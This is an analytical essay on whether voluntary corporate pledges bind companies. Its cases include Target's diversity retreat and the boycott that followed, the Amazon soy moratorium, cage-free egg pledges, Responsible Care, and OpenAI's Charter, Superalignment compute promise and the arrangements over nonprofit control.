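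Newman reported that more than 150,000 people signed up for the Lent campaign. If each would normally have spent $500 at Target that quarter, their absence accounts for $75 million, about a tenth of the fall in merchandise sales. Many others presumably stayed away without signing up, but they would have had to far outnumber those who did to account for the whole fall.

Target had also been losing ground to Walmart, and customers complained of untidy stores and unreliable stock, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Target posts biggest jump in comparable sales in 4 years*. Brian Cornell, the chief executive, believed that five months of falling consumer confidence, uncertainty about tariffs and the reaction to the January changes had each played a part, but he told investors that "we can't reliably estimate the impact of each one separately", according to Estrada (2025) in *Target's leadership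 shuffle*.

Target's reputation also suffered, with the share of people who would recommend it falling from 49% in January to 37% in May (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026 Cornell's successor, Michael Fiddelke, acknowledged that boycotts had affected sales. Executives have little reason to invent such a penalty, although a new one may find it convenient to blame past trouble on a predecessor's decision. The boycotts therefore probably cost Target some money, but nobody has established how much.

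### The chief executive and the recovery

Cornell's departure became public in August 2025. PBS News Hour's *Pastor leading Target boycott on the retailer's response* (2025) lists the boycott among the factors that pushed Cornell to step down. If so, the person who broke the promise was also punished for it, which is rare in companies and did not clearly happen at BP. But sales had also been weak for years under Cornell, which would be enough to unseat many chief executives. The board then chose Fiddelke, Cornell's chief operating officer and a 20-year company veteran, who did not restore the diversity goals. If the board had mainly objected to the broken promise, it would probably have wanted them back.

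Bryant and other leaders ended their boycott on 11 March 2026. They claimed victory, citing Target's pledge to complete its $2 billion investment in Black-owned businesses. Target said it had not reversed or reinstated any policy as a result of the talks, according to Axios' *Boycott over Target's diversity pullback ends, activists say* (2026). Some other organisers continued their own boycotts.

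By then, sales were recovering. Comparable sales rose by 5.6% in the first quarter of 2026, 3.8% in the second and 5.6% in the third, which ended on 31 October. The first-quarter gain more than made up for the decline in 2025 and left sales about 1.6% higher than two years before. Fiddelke had announced a $6 billion plan to remodel stores, improve staffing and restore the chain's reputation for stylish, affordable goods. ABC News' *Target will take momentum from strong third quarter* (2026) credits new products, faster delivery and price cuts.

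Customers returned even though the company had not restored its public diversity goals. The end of the main boycott may have helped, but the recovery suggests that the penalty for dropping the goals was temporary or that the state of the shops had always mattered more to customers. A firm that expects a boycott to fade after a year will be deterred much less than the worst quarter's figures would suggest.

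### Costco keeps its programme

The warehouse chain Costco refused to drop its DEI programme, despite pressure from activists and 19 Republican state attorneys general. In January 2025 its shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on the risks of keeping the programme, with more than 98% of votes against, according to Everhem's *Why Standing Firm on DEI Paid Off for Companies That Didn't Panic*. Behar (2025), who runs the campaign group As You Sow, counted more than 20 large companies where shareholders backed existing DEI programmes almost unanimously.

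These votes show that few investors wanted to force companies to retreat. They are weaker evidence that investors would have punished a retreat, since shareholders usually follow the board's advice on such proposals. Unlike the climate resolutions at BP, the Costco vote was not legally binding, so its managers remained free to change their minds.

Visits to Costco rose in every month from January to April 2025, while visits to Target fell in February, March and April. Some of Target's former customers wrote on its social media pages that they had switched to Costco. But visits to Costco were growing before Target announced its retreat on diversity, so the retreat cannot explain all of the growth.

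### Grumbach and Folsz on the S&P 500

Target and Costco are only two companies, and they differ in many ways besides their diversity policies. In August 2026 Jacob Grumbach of Berkeley and Hanna Folsz of Stanford published *Markets Do Not Punish Firms for Maintaining DEI*, which compares S&P 500 companies that kept their commitments after the order with companies that rolled them back.

They first had to decide which companies had done which. Executives sometimes contradict each other, and a company may rename a programme and otherwise leave it alone. Grumbach and Folsz therefore used four sources, according to HR Dive:

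- executives' public statements
- annual filings to the financial regulator
- shareholder votes on DEI proposals
- DEI Watch, a database that tracks companies' policies

Apple, Cisco, Costco, Delta, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft were among the companies that kept their commitments. Citigroup, Dollar General, IBM, Target and Walmart were among those that scaled back.

The researchers then calculated each company's abnormal return, the difference between its return and that of similar companies in the same industry. If shares in comparable retailers rise by 10% and one retailer's rise by 4%, its abnormal return is −6%. Without this adjustment, a general rise in dollar store shares could be mistaken for a reward for those companies' decisions about diversity.

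Companies that kept DEI and companies that cut it back performed about equally well, however the researchers classified them. Some versions of the analysis showed slightly stronger returns for companies that kept DEI. The average effect on revenue across all versions was 0.00, according to HRD's *Turns out, keeping DEI didn't cost companies a thing*. Even the shift in spending from Target to Costco caused no lasting difference between their share prices.

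The study could still have missed a modest penalty. If a typical company's share returns differ from those of its peers by 25% over a year, the average for 54 companies would differ by 25% / √54, or about 3.4%, by chance alone, so a real difference of 3% or 4% would be hard to detect.

Companies also chose which group to join. Those with the most to lose from a boycott had a reason to keep their programmes, while those with the most to fear from the government had a reason to drop them. If every company had judged its own position correctly, the two groups could perform equally well even though many companies would have done worse by choosing differently. The study is therefore good evidence that neither choice was disastrous for large companies on average, but it does not measure what Costco would have lost by breaking its promise.

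### Why customers turned on Target

Walmart also cut back its DEI programmes, yet its comparable US sales rose by 4.5% in the quarter when Target's fell, according to HR Grapevine's *Target suffers sales slump after move to end diversity commitments*. This suggests that breaking the promise was not enough by itself to drive customers away.

Target had openly advertised its commitment to racial justice in previous years, and its customers had believed it. Bryant said he chose Target because it was "the only one we invited to the cookout", and called its retreat a betrayal of DEI as well as an abandonment, according to TheGrio's *Dr. Jamal Bryant announces end to his nationwide Target boycott* (2026). This fits Connelly and Trudell's finding that investors punish misconduct more when a company has a record of virtuous talk. It also means that companies can reduce the risk of a boycott by publicizing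 their promises less.

Target's customers could easily go elsewhere, since most of what it sells is also available at Walmart, Costco or Amazon. Bill Kirk, an analyst at Roth Capital, argued that shoppers no longer had a compelling reason to use Target, which made a boycott "far simpler to execute". The same weakness would have reduced Target's sales even without a boycott, which is another reason the two effects are hard to separate.

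Finally, the boycott had organisers. The churches gave it a start date, a list of demands and a large membership that met every week. Target's customers therefore satisfied Weeks's condition that an audience must be able to act together. The emissions targets of 2020 had no such organisers.

### When audiences want opposite things

Keeping a DEI promise also annoyed part of the audience. Conservative shoppers had boycotted Bud Light beer in 2023 after a transgender person promoted it on social media, and Grumbach considers this the only right-wing boycott that damaged a company's business. Target had also faced a backlash over merchandise for Pride, the annual LGBTQ celebration.

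Investors were also divided, as they were at BP. Briscoe-Tran and Siegel (2025) studied share prices when Florida announced a law in December 2021 that restricted corporate DEI programmes. Affected companies lost an average of 0.4% to 1.2% of their value relative to others. The losses were concentrated in companies whose investors cared more about social goals, while the remaining companies gained. The pattern reversed when a federal court blocked the law in August 2022. The study measures how investors value DEI, not how they value companies keeping their word, but it shows that a small average change can hide strong, opposite reactions.

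Suppose a retailer's diversity programme costs $5 million a year. Dropping it would lose $60 million of profit from customers who support the programme and gain $45 million from customers who dislike it. The net loss of $15 million is more than the programme costs, so the retailer keeps its promise. Now suppose the government threatens companies that have such programmes, and the retailer sees a one in ten chance that keeping its programme would lose it contracts worth $300 million in profit. Keeping the programme now has an expected cost of $35 million, so the retailer drops it, even though its supporters would be as angry as before.

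In this example, nine out of ten companies that defied the threat would escape unharmed. The Berkeley researchers found that the administration carried out no major regulatory retaliation against companies that kept DEI, and Grumbach concludes that firms had more freedom to resist than they thought. That may well be right, but their fear in January 2025 could still have been reasonable, because nobody then knew how officials would enforce the order. Officials also had less reason to retaliate once most companies had given way.

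The threat became more concrete in 2026. In March a second order, EO 14398, extended the certification requirement to subcontractors and threatened violators with exclusion from government work. In April IBM agreed to pay more than $17 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that its diversity practices had broken the terms of its federal contracts. The allegations went back to 2019, so scaling back its programme had not protected the company. One was that IBM had linked executives' bonuses to demographic targets. Linking pay to a promise is one of the better ways to make managers keep it, but here it also gave the government evidence against the company.

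Companies that sell to the government seem to have responded to this pressure. In the survey by Catalyst and the Meltzer Center, 51% of federal contractors had reduced their inclusion efforts, while 52% of other companies were increasing theirs. McCarty and Steel also found that contractors pulled back more in 2025. The banks that left the net-zero alliance had faced a similar threat from Texas, which could deny them state contracts.

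McCarty and Steel found that the retreat was broad, so the threat to contracts cannot explain all of it. Some executives may never have liked the programmes and welcomed an excuse to end them. Officials also disagreed with one another. Nineteen attorneys general pressed Costco to drop its programme, while 16 others jointly issued guidance that workplace DEI was legal. Grumbach does not expect many companies to revive the programmes they dropped, even though the consequences of keeping them turned out to be manageable.

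## Pledges with outside checks

BP, the banks and Target all went back on public promises, but some voluntary pledges have changed companies' behavior for years. Two of the best-documented successes come from farming. Soy traders agreed not to buy beans from newly cleared rainforest, and food companies promised to stop using eggs from caged hens. In both cases, outsiders tracked who was complying.

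### The Amazon soy moratorium

In May 2006 the campaign group Greenpeace published a report that linked three American commodity traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the clearing of millions of hectares of the Amazon. By July, two Brazilian trade associations had announced that their members, who handled 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon, would not buy soy from newly cleared land there. The ban was supposed to last two years, but the traders kept renewing it and in 2016 extended it indefinitely. The cut-off date for clearing later moved from July 2006 to July 2008.

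Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, describe how a working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies checked compliance. The group commissioned yearly maps of where soy was growing and compared them with the government's satellite records of deforestation to find soy on land cleared after the cut-off. It used field visits and a public register of rural properties to help identify the farms responsible, then put them on a list that traders had to check before buying.

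Rausch reports in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the monitored area was equivalent to 98% of the soy area in the 2018/19 season, and that the group examined clearings of more than 25 hectares. A farmer who planted soy on a large new clearing was therefore likely to be caught, whereas hardly anyone noticed when companies missed their 2020 emissions targets.

The traders, not the farmers, had made the promise under pressure from campaigners and foreign buyers, and they enforced it by refusing to buy from farms on the list. Those farms lost access to most of the market, so the penalty did not depend on anyone being angry.

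### How much forest it saved

Deforestation on Amazon land suitable for soy fell from 3.2% a year before the moratorium to 1.1% a year between 2006 and 2016. The government was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly during this period, and crop prices fell, so the moratorium can't account for the whole decline. Heilmayr and colleagues separated its effect by using the fact that it covered only soy and only the Amazon, which left the neighbouring Cerrado, a region of savanna and woodland, exempt.

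After 2006, yearly deforestation in the Amazon fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land suitable for soy than on other land. But something other than the moratorium might have discouraged soy farmers everywhere. In the Cerrado, which the moratorium didn't cover, the gap was 0.42 points. Subtracting that leaves 0.56 points. A single model fitted to all the land, which also accounts for other influences, gives 0.66 points.

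The moratorium cut deforestation on the affected land by about 35% and saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest in its first decade, an area roughly the size of Kuwait. The estimate of forest saved is uncertain, ranging from 9,000 to 27,000 square kilometres. The moratorium accounts for only about a quarter of the fall in deforestation on this land since 2002.

Farmers could have responded to the moratorium by clearing forest elsewhere. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign of this in nearby areas but could not rule it out farther away, so the moratorium may have saved less forest overall than it saved in the Amazon.

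The most useful result for other pledges concerns monitoring. The moratorium nominally covered the whole Amazon, but the working group checked only districts with a substantial amount of soy, and farms joined the property register at different times. This let the researchers compare soy land under different combinations of rules:

| What applied to the land | Change in yearly deforestation |
|---|---|
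| Property register only | No significant change |
| Moratorium only | No significant change |
| Moratorium and property register | 1.15 points lower |
| Moratorium and satellite checks | 1.14 points lower |
| All three | 1.53 points lower |

The traders' promise had no detectable effect where nobody could trace a breach to a farm. Part of the difference may arise because the working group chose to monitor the districts with the most soy, which had more soy-related clearing to prevent. But the register had no effect by itself either, which suggests that the pact needed both a penalty and a way to identify the farms in breach.

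### The traders leave

The moratorium also cost little to keep for most of its life. In *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) estimate that 9.7 to 15 million hectares of Amazon land suitable for soy had lost its forest before the cut-off. Farmers could expand onto this land, and the area under soy more than tripled. They also found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received under the moratorium and those in nearby regions outside it.

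Soy farmers still objected, because the moratorium was stricter than the law. Brazilian law lets farmers in the Amazon clear 20% of a property, but traders would not buy soy grown on any land cleared after the cut-off. Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state, responded with a law that withdrew tax breaks from companies whose environmental standards went beyond legal requirements, and other states passed similar laws. These laws made it more expensive for companies to keep a voluntary promise, as Texas had done with the banks.

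The traders also faced the same antitrust objection as the banks' net-zero alliance. Brazil's competition regulator, CADE, was investigating whether they had acted as a cartel by enforcing the pact together. In September 2025 it ordered them to suspend the moratorium from 1 January 2026, according to *Amazon Soy Moratorium*, an encyclopedia entry. The case later went on hold while the Supreme Court considered the dispute.

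The largest traders announced on 25 December 2025 that they were leaving the moratorium, according to Mongabay's *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat* (2026). Their trade association, Abiove, said that individual companies could stay in if they gave up the tax breaks. By July 2026 the moratorium's website no longer listed any signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

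The audience for the promise may also have become less important. In NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur*, an opponent of the pact said it was designed for European customers, who now account for less than 14% of Brazil's soy exports. Traders that sell most of their soy elsewhere have less to lose by disappointing Europeans. But the figure covers the whole country, and Rausch and colleagues say Europe and China together still buy a substantial share of the soy from the Amazon.

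On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional and that the states could withhold tax incentives from those who followed it. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, noted that Abiove welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense. The main association of soy farmers in Mato Grosso promised to fight any new agreement that imposed the same restrictions. At the end of November, Garattoni (2026), in *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*, still described the moratorium as abandoned.

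Rausch and colleagues project that the end of the moratorium will cause an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over the next decade, give or take 0.67 million. They base this on the earlier estimate of how much deforestation the moratorium prevented, so the projection is subject to that estimate's uncertainty and assumes that ending the moratorium will reverse its effect. The Swiss branch of the conservation group WWF funded the work, and WWF's Brazilian branch took part in the court case. Most of the departing traders still have their own public commitments to reduce deforestation, but without a shared list, a farmer whom one trader refuses can more easily sell to another.

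The pact used satellites to monitor farmers but had no way to stop the traders from leaving. The traders complied for almost 20 years while the promise cost them little, then left within months once keeping it threatened their tax breaks.

### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups have won promises from more than 2,750 companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. They usually approach a company privately and, if it refuses, move on to petitions, protests and messages to its executives until it publishes a pledge. Most of these pledges date from 2015 or later, and the most common deadline was 2025, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*.

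The campaigners then keep track of the pledges. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal welfare groups, publishes an annual ranking that separates "Early Birds", which are keeping their promises, from "Bad Eggs", according to The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report*. The Humane League, an American animal welfare group, publishes a similar tracker for the United States. A company can still delete a pledge from its website, but the campaigners will have a record of its wording and deadline. Nobody tracked the 320 emissions targets that disappeared before 2020 as persistently.

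The threat of bad publicity sometimes works quickly. REWE, a large German retail group, had stopped providing updates on its pledge. According to The Humane League, REWE reinstated the commitment 11 days after the ranking named it and said it was 83% of the way to meeting it worldwide. The campaigners have an interest in telling this story, but the timing is hard to explain if the ranking had no effect.

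*Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reported that, as of July 2025, companies had met 92% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2024, up from 89% a year earlier. The count covered 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*, so roughly 90 had not met their pledges. By comparison, 61% of companies with 2020 emissions targets reported meeting them.

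The Open Wing Alliance compiled the 92% figure itself. Its members need companies to believe that everyone else is complying, and they raise money by showing that their campaigns work. A pledge counts as met once the company itself announces that all its eggs are cage-free, and every company has equal weight. If nine small chains that buy a million eggs each keep their promises and a manufacturer that buys 91 million does not, the success rate is 90%, but only 9% of the eggs are cage-free.

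The count also stopped just before the largest group of pledges, more than 1,000, fell due in 2025. Results since then are more mixed. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026), a Humane League press release, lists Hershey and Campbell's among the American manufacturers that kept their pledges, and reports that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods missed their 2025 deadlines and removed their policies. The supermarket chain Kroger also missed its deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. The Humane League's *Tell Corporate Execs* accuses six global companies, including Unilever and Aldi Süd, of abandoning their pledges, so public criticism does not always work.

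Companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide have made much more progress in the West than in Asia. The companies reported the figures below themselves, and campaigners collected them in LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026).

| Company | Western markets | Asia |
|---|---|---|
| IHG (hotels meeting the pledge) | 99.2% in the US | 0% in Greater China |
| Marriott (egg spending at hotels it manages) | 90.84% in the US | 59.13% in Greater China |
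| Unilever (eggs) | 100% in Europe and North America | 7% in Asia and Oceania (2023) |

Since each company made the same promise in both places, the promise alone can't explain the difference. The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) reports that nearly half of American hens are now cage-free, which makes the eggs easier to find in the United States, and that ten states have passed cage-free laws. Some American companies would therefore have switched without a pledge, although the pledges probably encouraged farmers to invest in cage-free barns.

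In Asia, where cage-free egg pledges are harder to keep, several companies have rewritten them. Kraft Heinz, which also missed its 2020 emissions target, now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Elsewhere it will "continue to monitor the availability and affordability of cage-free eggs". Sodexo, a catering company, has extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries, and Unilever has said it will end its global commitment.

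### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried voluntary rules without outside checks. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster badly damaged the industry's reputation. In 1988 the industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of good practice on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. Members assessed their own compliance, and the programme had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

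King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database to which American plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those of similar-sized plants in the same part of the industry. They then compared how quickly members and non-members of the program improved.

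Pollution fell across the industry, but members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that were dirtier than others in their part of the industry were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox argue that a company could benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work. If membership improves a company's image equally whether or not it follows the codes, the company saves money by ignoring them.

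The comparison is not an experiment, and members may have been slower for reasons unrelated to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used statistical methods to correct for companies' choice to join and extended the data to 2001. They found that plants owned by participating companies produced about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Even if this estimate is too high, there is little sign that the unchecked promise reduced pollution. The association later made outside certification a condition of membership.

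The failure is striking because anyone could look up how much pollution a plant had released. But the codes mostly concerned how companies managed their operations and did not set an emissions level for each plant, so high emissions did not prove that a company had broken its pledge.

### Earnings forecasts and dividends

Investors barely reacted when companies missed their emissions targets, but they react strongly to disappointing financial results. Before each quarterly report, analysts publish forecasts of a company's profit per share, often with guidance from the company. Skinner and Sloan's *Earnings Surprises, Growth Expectations, and Stock Returns* (2002) found that shares in fast-growing companies fell much more after disappointing results than they rose after good ones.

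Executives go to great lengths to avoid missing an earnings target. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 of them. To meet a target, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value. Few companies have made comparable sacrifices for a climate target. The survey also shows a drawback of such a strong commitment, since managers may damage the business to keep it.

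Dividends, the regular payments that companies make to shareholders, work in a similar way. A company usually has no legal duty to keep paying them, but investors expect it to. *Price Reactions to Dividend Initiations and Omissions* (Michaely, Thaler and Womack, 1995) found that a company's shares fell by about 7% over three days when it stopped paying a dividend, and rose by about 3.4% when it started. For a company worth $10 billion, a 7% fall is a loss of $700 million, at least 20 times what a company of that size gained by announcing an emissions pledge in the most favourable study.

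These losses are only partly audience costs. A company that stops paying a dividend is often short of cash, so its shares would probably be worth less even if it had never paid one. Investors who react to a missed forecast are also reacting partly to the lower profits. The clearest sign of an extra penalty is that executives worry about missing a forecast by a single cent per share, a trivial amount of profit. Many of the executives Graham and colleagues interviewed feared that investors would assume a healthy company could have found the extra cent and would suspect bigger problems.

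Investors can easily punish a missed forecast because it has a number and a fixed date. External auditors check the annual accounts, and thousands of professionals are waiting for the results. Investors who sell early avoid further losses, so each has a reason to act without waiting for the others. A boycott is harder to sustain because every shopper gives something up and no single shopper makes much difference. The emissions targets that expired in 2020 also had numbers and dates, but investors had little to gain by selling when a company missed one.

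## OpenAI's founding charter and nonprofit control

Shareholders react quickly to a missed forecast because they own part of the company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders and made its promises to humanity as a whole. The public cannot sell shares in a nonprofit or dismiss its board, but in the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could therefore object when OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business.

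### What OpenAI promised

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would build value "for everyone rather than shareholders", would encourage its researchers to publish, and would share any patents with the world. Donors, including co-chairs Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction over the following few years.

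The statement exists in two versions. The one on OpenAI's website calls for AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as possible", while the press release that *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced on the same day has "as is possible safely". The reason for the difference is unclear.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI stated that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits everyone. It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. It also qualified its earlier promise of openness, saying it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published.

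The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that a race to build AGI would leave developers without time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

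### Why nobody outside can check the trigger

The trigger has a number and a time limit, like an earnings forecast, but outsiders could not tell when a rival had met it. Someone would have to estimate the rival's chance of success, which depends on unpublished research and on how much computing power the rival can get. OpenAI would make its own estimate and has not promised to publish it.

Suppose the rival's staff put the chance at 60% and OpenAI's staff put it at 45%. If the rival builds AGI 18 months later, that does not prove OpenAI's estimate wrong, because events with a 45% chance happen often. The outcome therefore would not show that OpenAI had broken its promise.

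OpenAI would also decide whether the rival was value-aligned and whether it was ahead, so OpenAI would never have to stop as long as it expected to finish first. If it carried on when it should have stopped, it would be backing in, a kind of reversal that people punished lightly or not at all in the survey experiments.

Keeping the promise could also be very expensive. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. If helping a rival cost OpenAI half of that, c in the rule p × a > c would be $426 billion. If p, the chance that anyone could establish a breach, were one in twenty, the penalty a would have to be more than $8.5 trillion for the promise to bind.

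A private contract may have weakened the clause a year after OpenAI published it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's account of the 2019 negotiations over Microsoft's investment. Dario Amodei, a senior researcher who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the clause at the top. Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing in June, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI.

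The provision let an investor veto a merger between OpenAI and a rival, which was one obvious way to carry out the Charter's clause on assisting a rival. It did not cancel the clause, because OpenAI could have assisted a rival without merging. Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed even though Amodei read it aloud, and Amodei had to get a colleague to confirm it. Altman does not remember this. Amodei could object because he was inside the company, whereas the public could see only the Charter.

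### The capped-profit company and OpenAI's case for it

OpenAI gives its own account of these years in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. By 2018 the board had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power that advanced AI needed. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, required over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

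In 2019 OpenAI created what it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, which adopted the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

The new structure ended the freedom from financial obligations that OpenAI had advertised in 2015, but OpenAI argues that the change saved its mission. Without capital, it says, it would have fallen behind richer companies that had no commitment to the public, and a few of them might then have controlled AGI. It also cites ChatGPT's free version as evidence that ordinary people benefit. The Charter gives the argument about capital some support, because in it OpenAI anticipated needing "substantial resources" and said it had to be at the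 cutting edge to influence how AI affects society.

This is a reasonable argument for raising money, since a lab that cannot afford to train advanced models has little influence over how others build them. But the same argument could justify almost any later concession to investors, and it fits badly with the promise to assist a rival. In the Charter, OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped somebody else build beneficial AGI. In the 2025 letter, it gave Google, Meta and Musk's xAI as examples of rivals and described for-profit competitors as lacking a charitable commitment. If OpenAI sees its competitors that way, hardly any could count as value-aligned, and the promise would almost never apply.

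OpenAI had also used the structure to reassure people. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the assist clause and the cap on returns as ways of keeping the company's incentives in line with a good outcome, but OpenAI has since removed the cap.

### The board crisis of November 2023

The nonprofit's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman and removed him and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, from the board. The staff rebelled, with virtually all employees supporting Altman, and he returned as chief executive within days. Several of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

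OpenAI's employees met Weeks's first condition for an audience because they had the means and the incentive to act together, and they did so against the board. The groups that later petitioned Bonta argued that the staff were protecting their own financial stakes, which OpenAI called an "outrageous claim". The board had publicly complained about Altman's candour, not about a breach of the Charter, so the dispute does not clearly show whether staff would punish a broken promise.

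OpenAI says that the nonprofit emerged stronger. It added five independent directors in the following months, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. But the new directors had just seen that directors could lose their seats for dismissing a chief executive whom the staff supported.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised that over four years the team would get 20% of the computing power the company had obtained so far. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request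 for comment.

One of these people said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the last year. On that last reading, OpenAI would not be in breach until July 2027. The promise also applied only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total grew fivefold, a fifth of the original amount would be 4% of the new total.

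The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Leike complained publicly that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage had got worse after the board crisis, in which Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, but one said it had existed from the start.

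Only employees could see the breach as it happened, and departing staff had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing shares. Such agreements make a breach less likely to become known.

When the news site Vox reported the terms of the exit agreements, Altman said that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that OpenAI had never enforced them and that it was changing its paperwork. The bad publicity drew a quick response on the agreements, but the team still did not get its computing power. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety, with more emphasis on testing models under development. Leike and at least six other safety researchers left within a few months, which was probably a real loss to OpenAI, but evidently one it was willing to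 accept.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

By late 2024, the structure OpenAI had created in 2019 was making it hard to raise money. Many potential investors declined to invest because they could not buy ordinary shares, and those who did invest required OpenAI to change its structure soon. In December, OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business.

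Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October, when news of the plan first emerged. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta could also intervene because OpenAI holds charitable assets in California.

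Other objectors could not veto the plan, but they could ask a judge or an official to act. In a court brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, a group of former employees called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard". In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Officials tend to claim credit, but OpenAI gave a similar account in its letter to Bonta, which attributed the decision to the board's own deliberation, consultation with civic leaders and discussions with both offices. OpenAI had a reason to flatter Bonta, who was still reviewing its plans, but only because he could cause it trouble.

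### The attorneys general's terms

In the October 2025 recapitalisation, the capped-profit company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. Microsoft received 27% of the shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), and the nonprofit kept about a quarter.

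Jennings announced that she would not object, and Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The two sets of terms overlap heavily. The main ones each have a limit:

| Term | Limit |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The nonprofit's board may give up the special shares that carry this power |
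| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits | The California agreement does not define a safety or security issue |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds | Only the committee's chair and one other nonprofit director have to stay off the company's board |
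| California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or control | The agreement provides for notice, not a veto |
| The company must publish the Charter | The 21-day rule does not mention changes to the Charter |

These terms legally prevent management from dropping a commitment by itself. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. The agreement also makes breaches easier to notice, because the company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year and its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. For major transactions, the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

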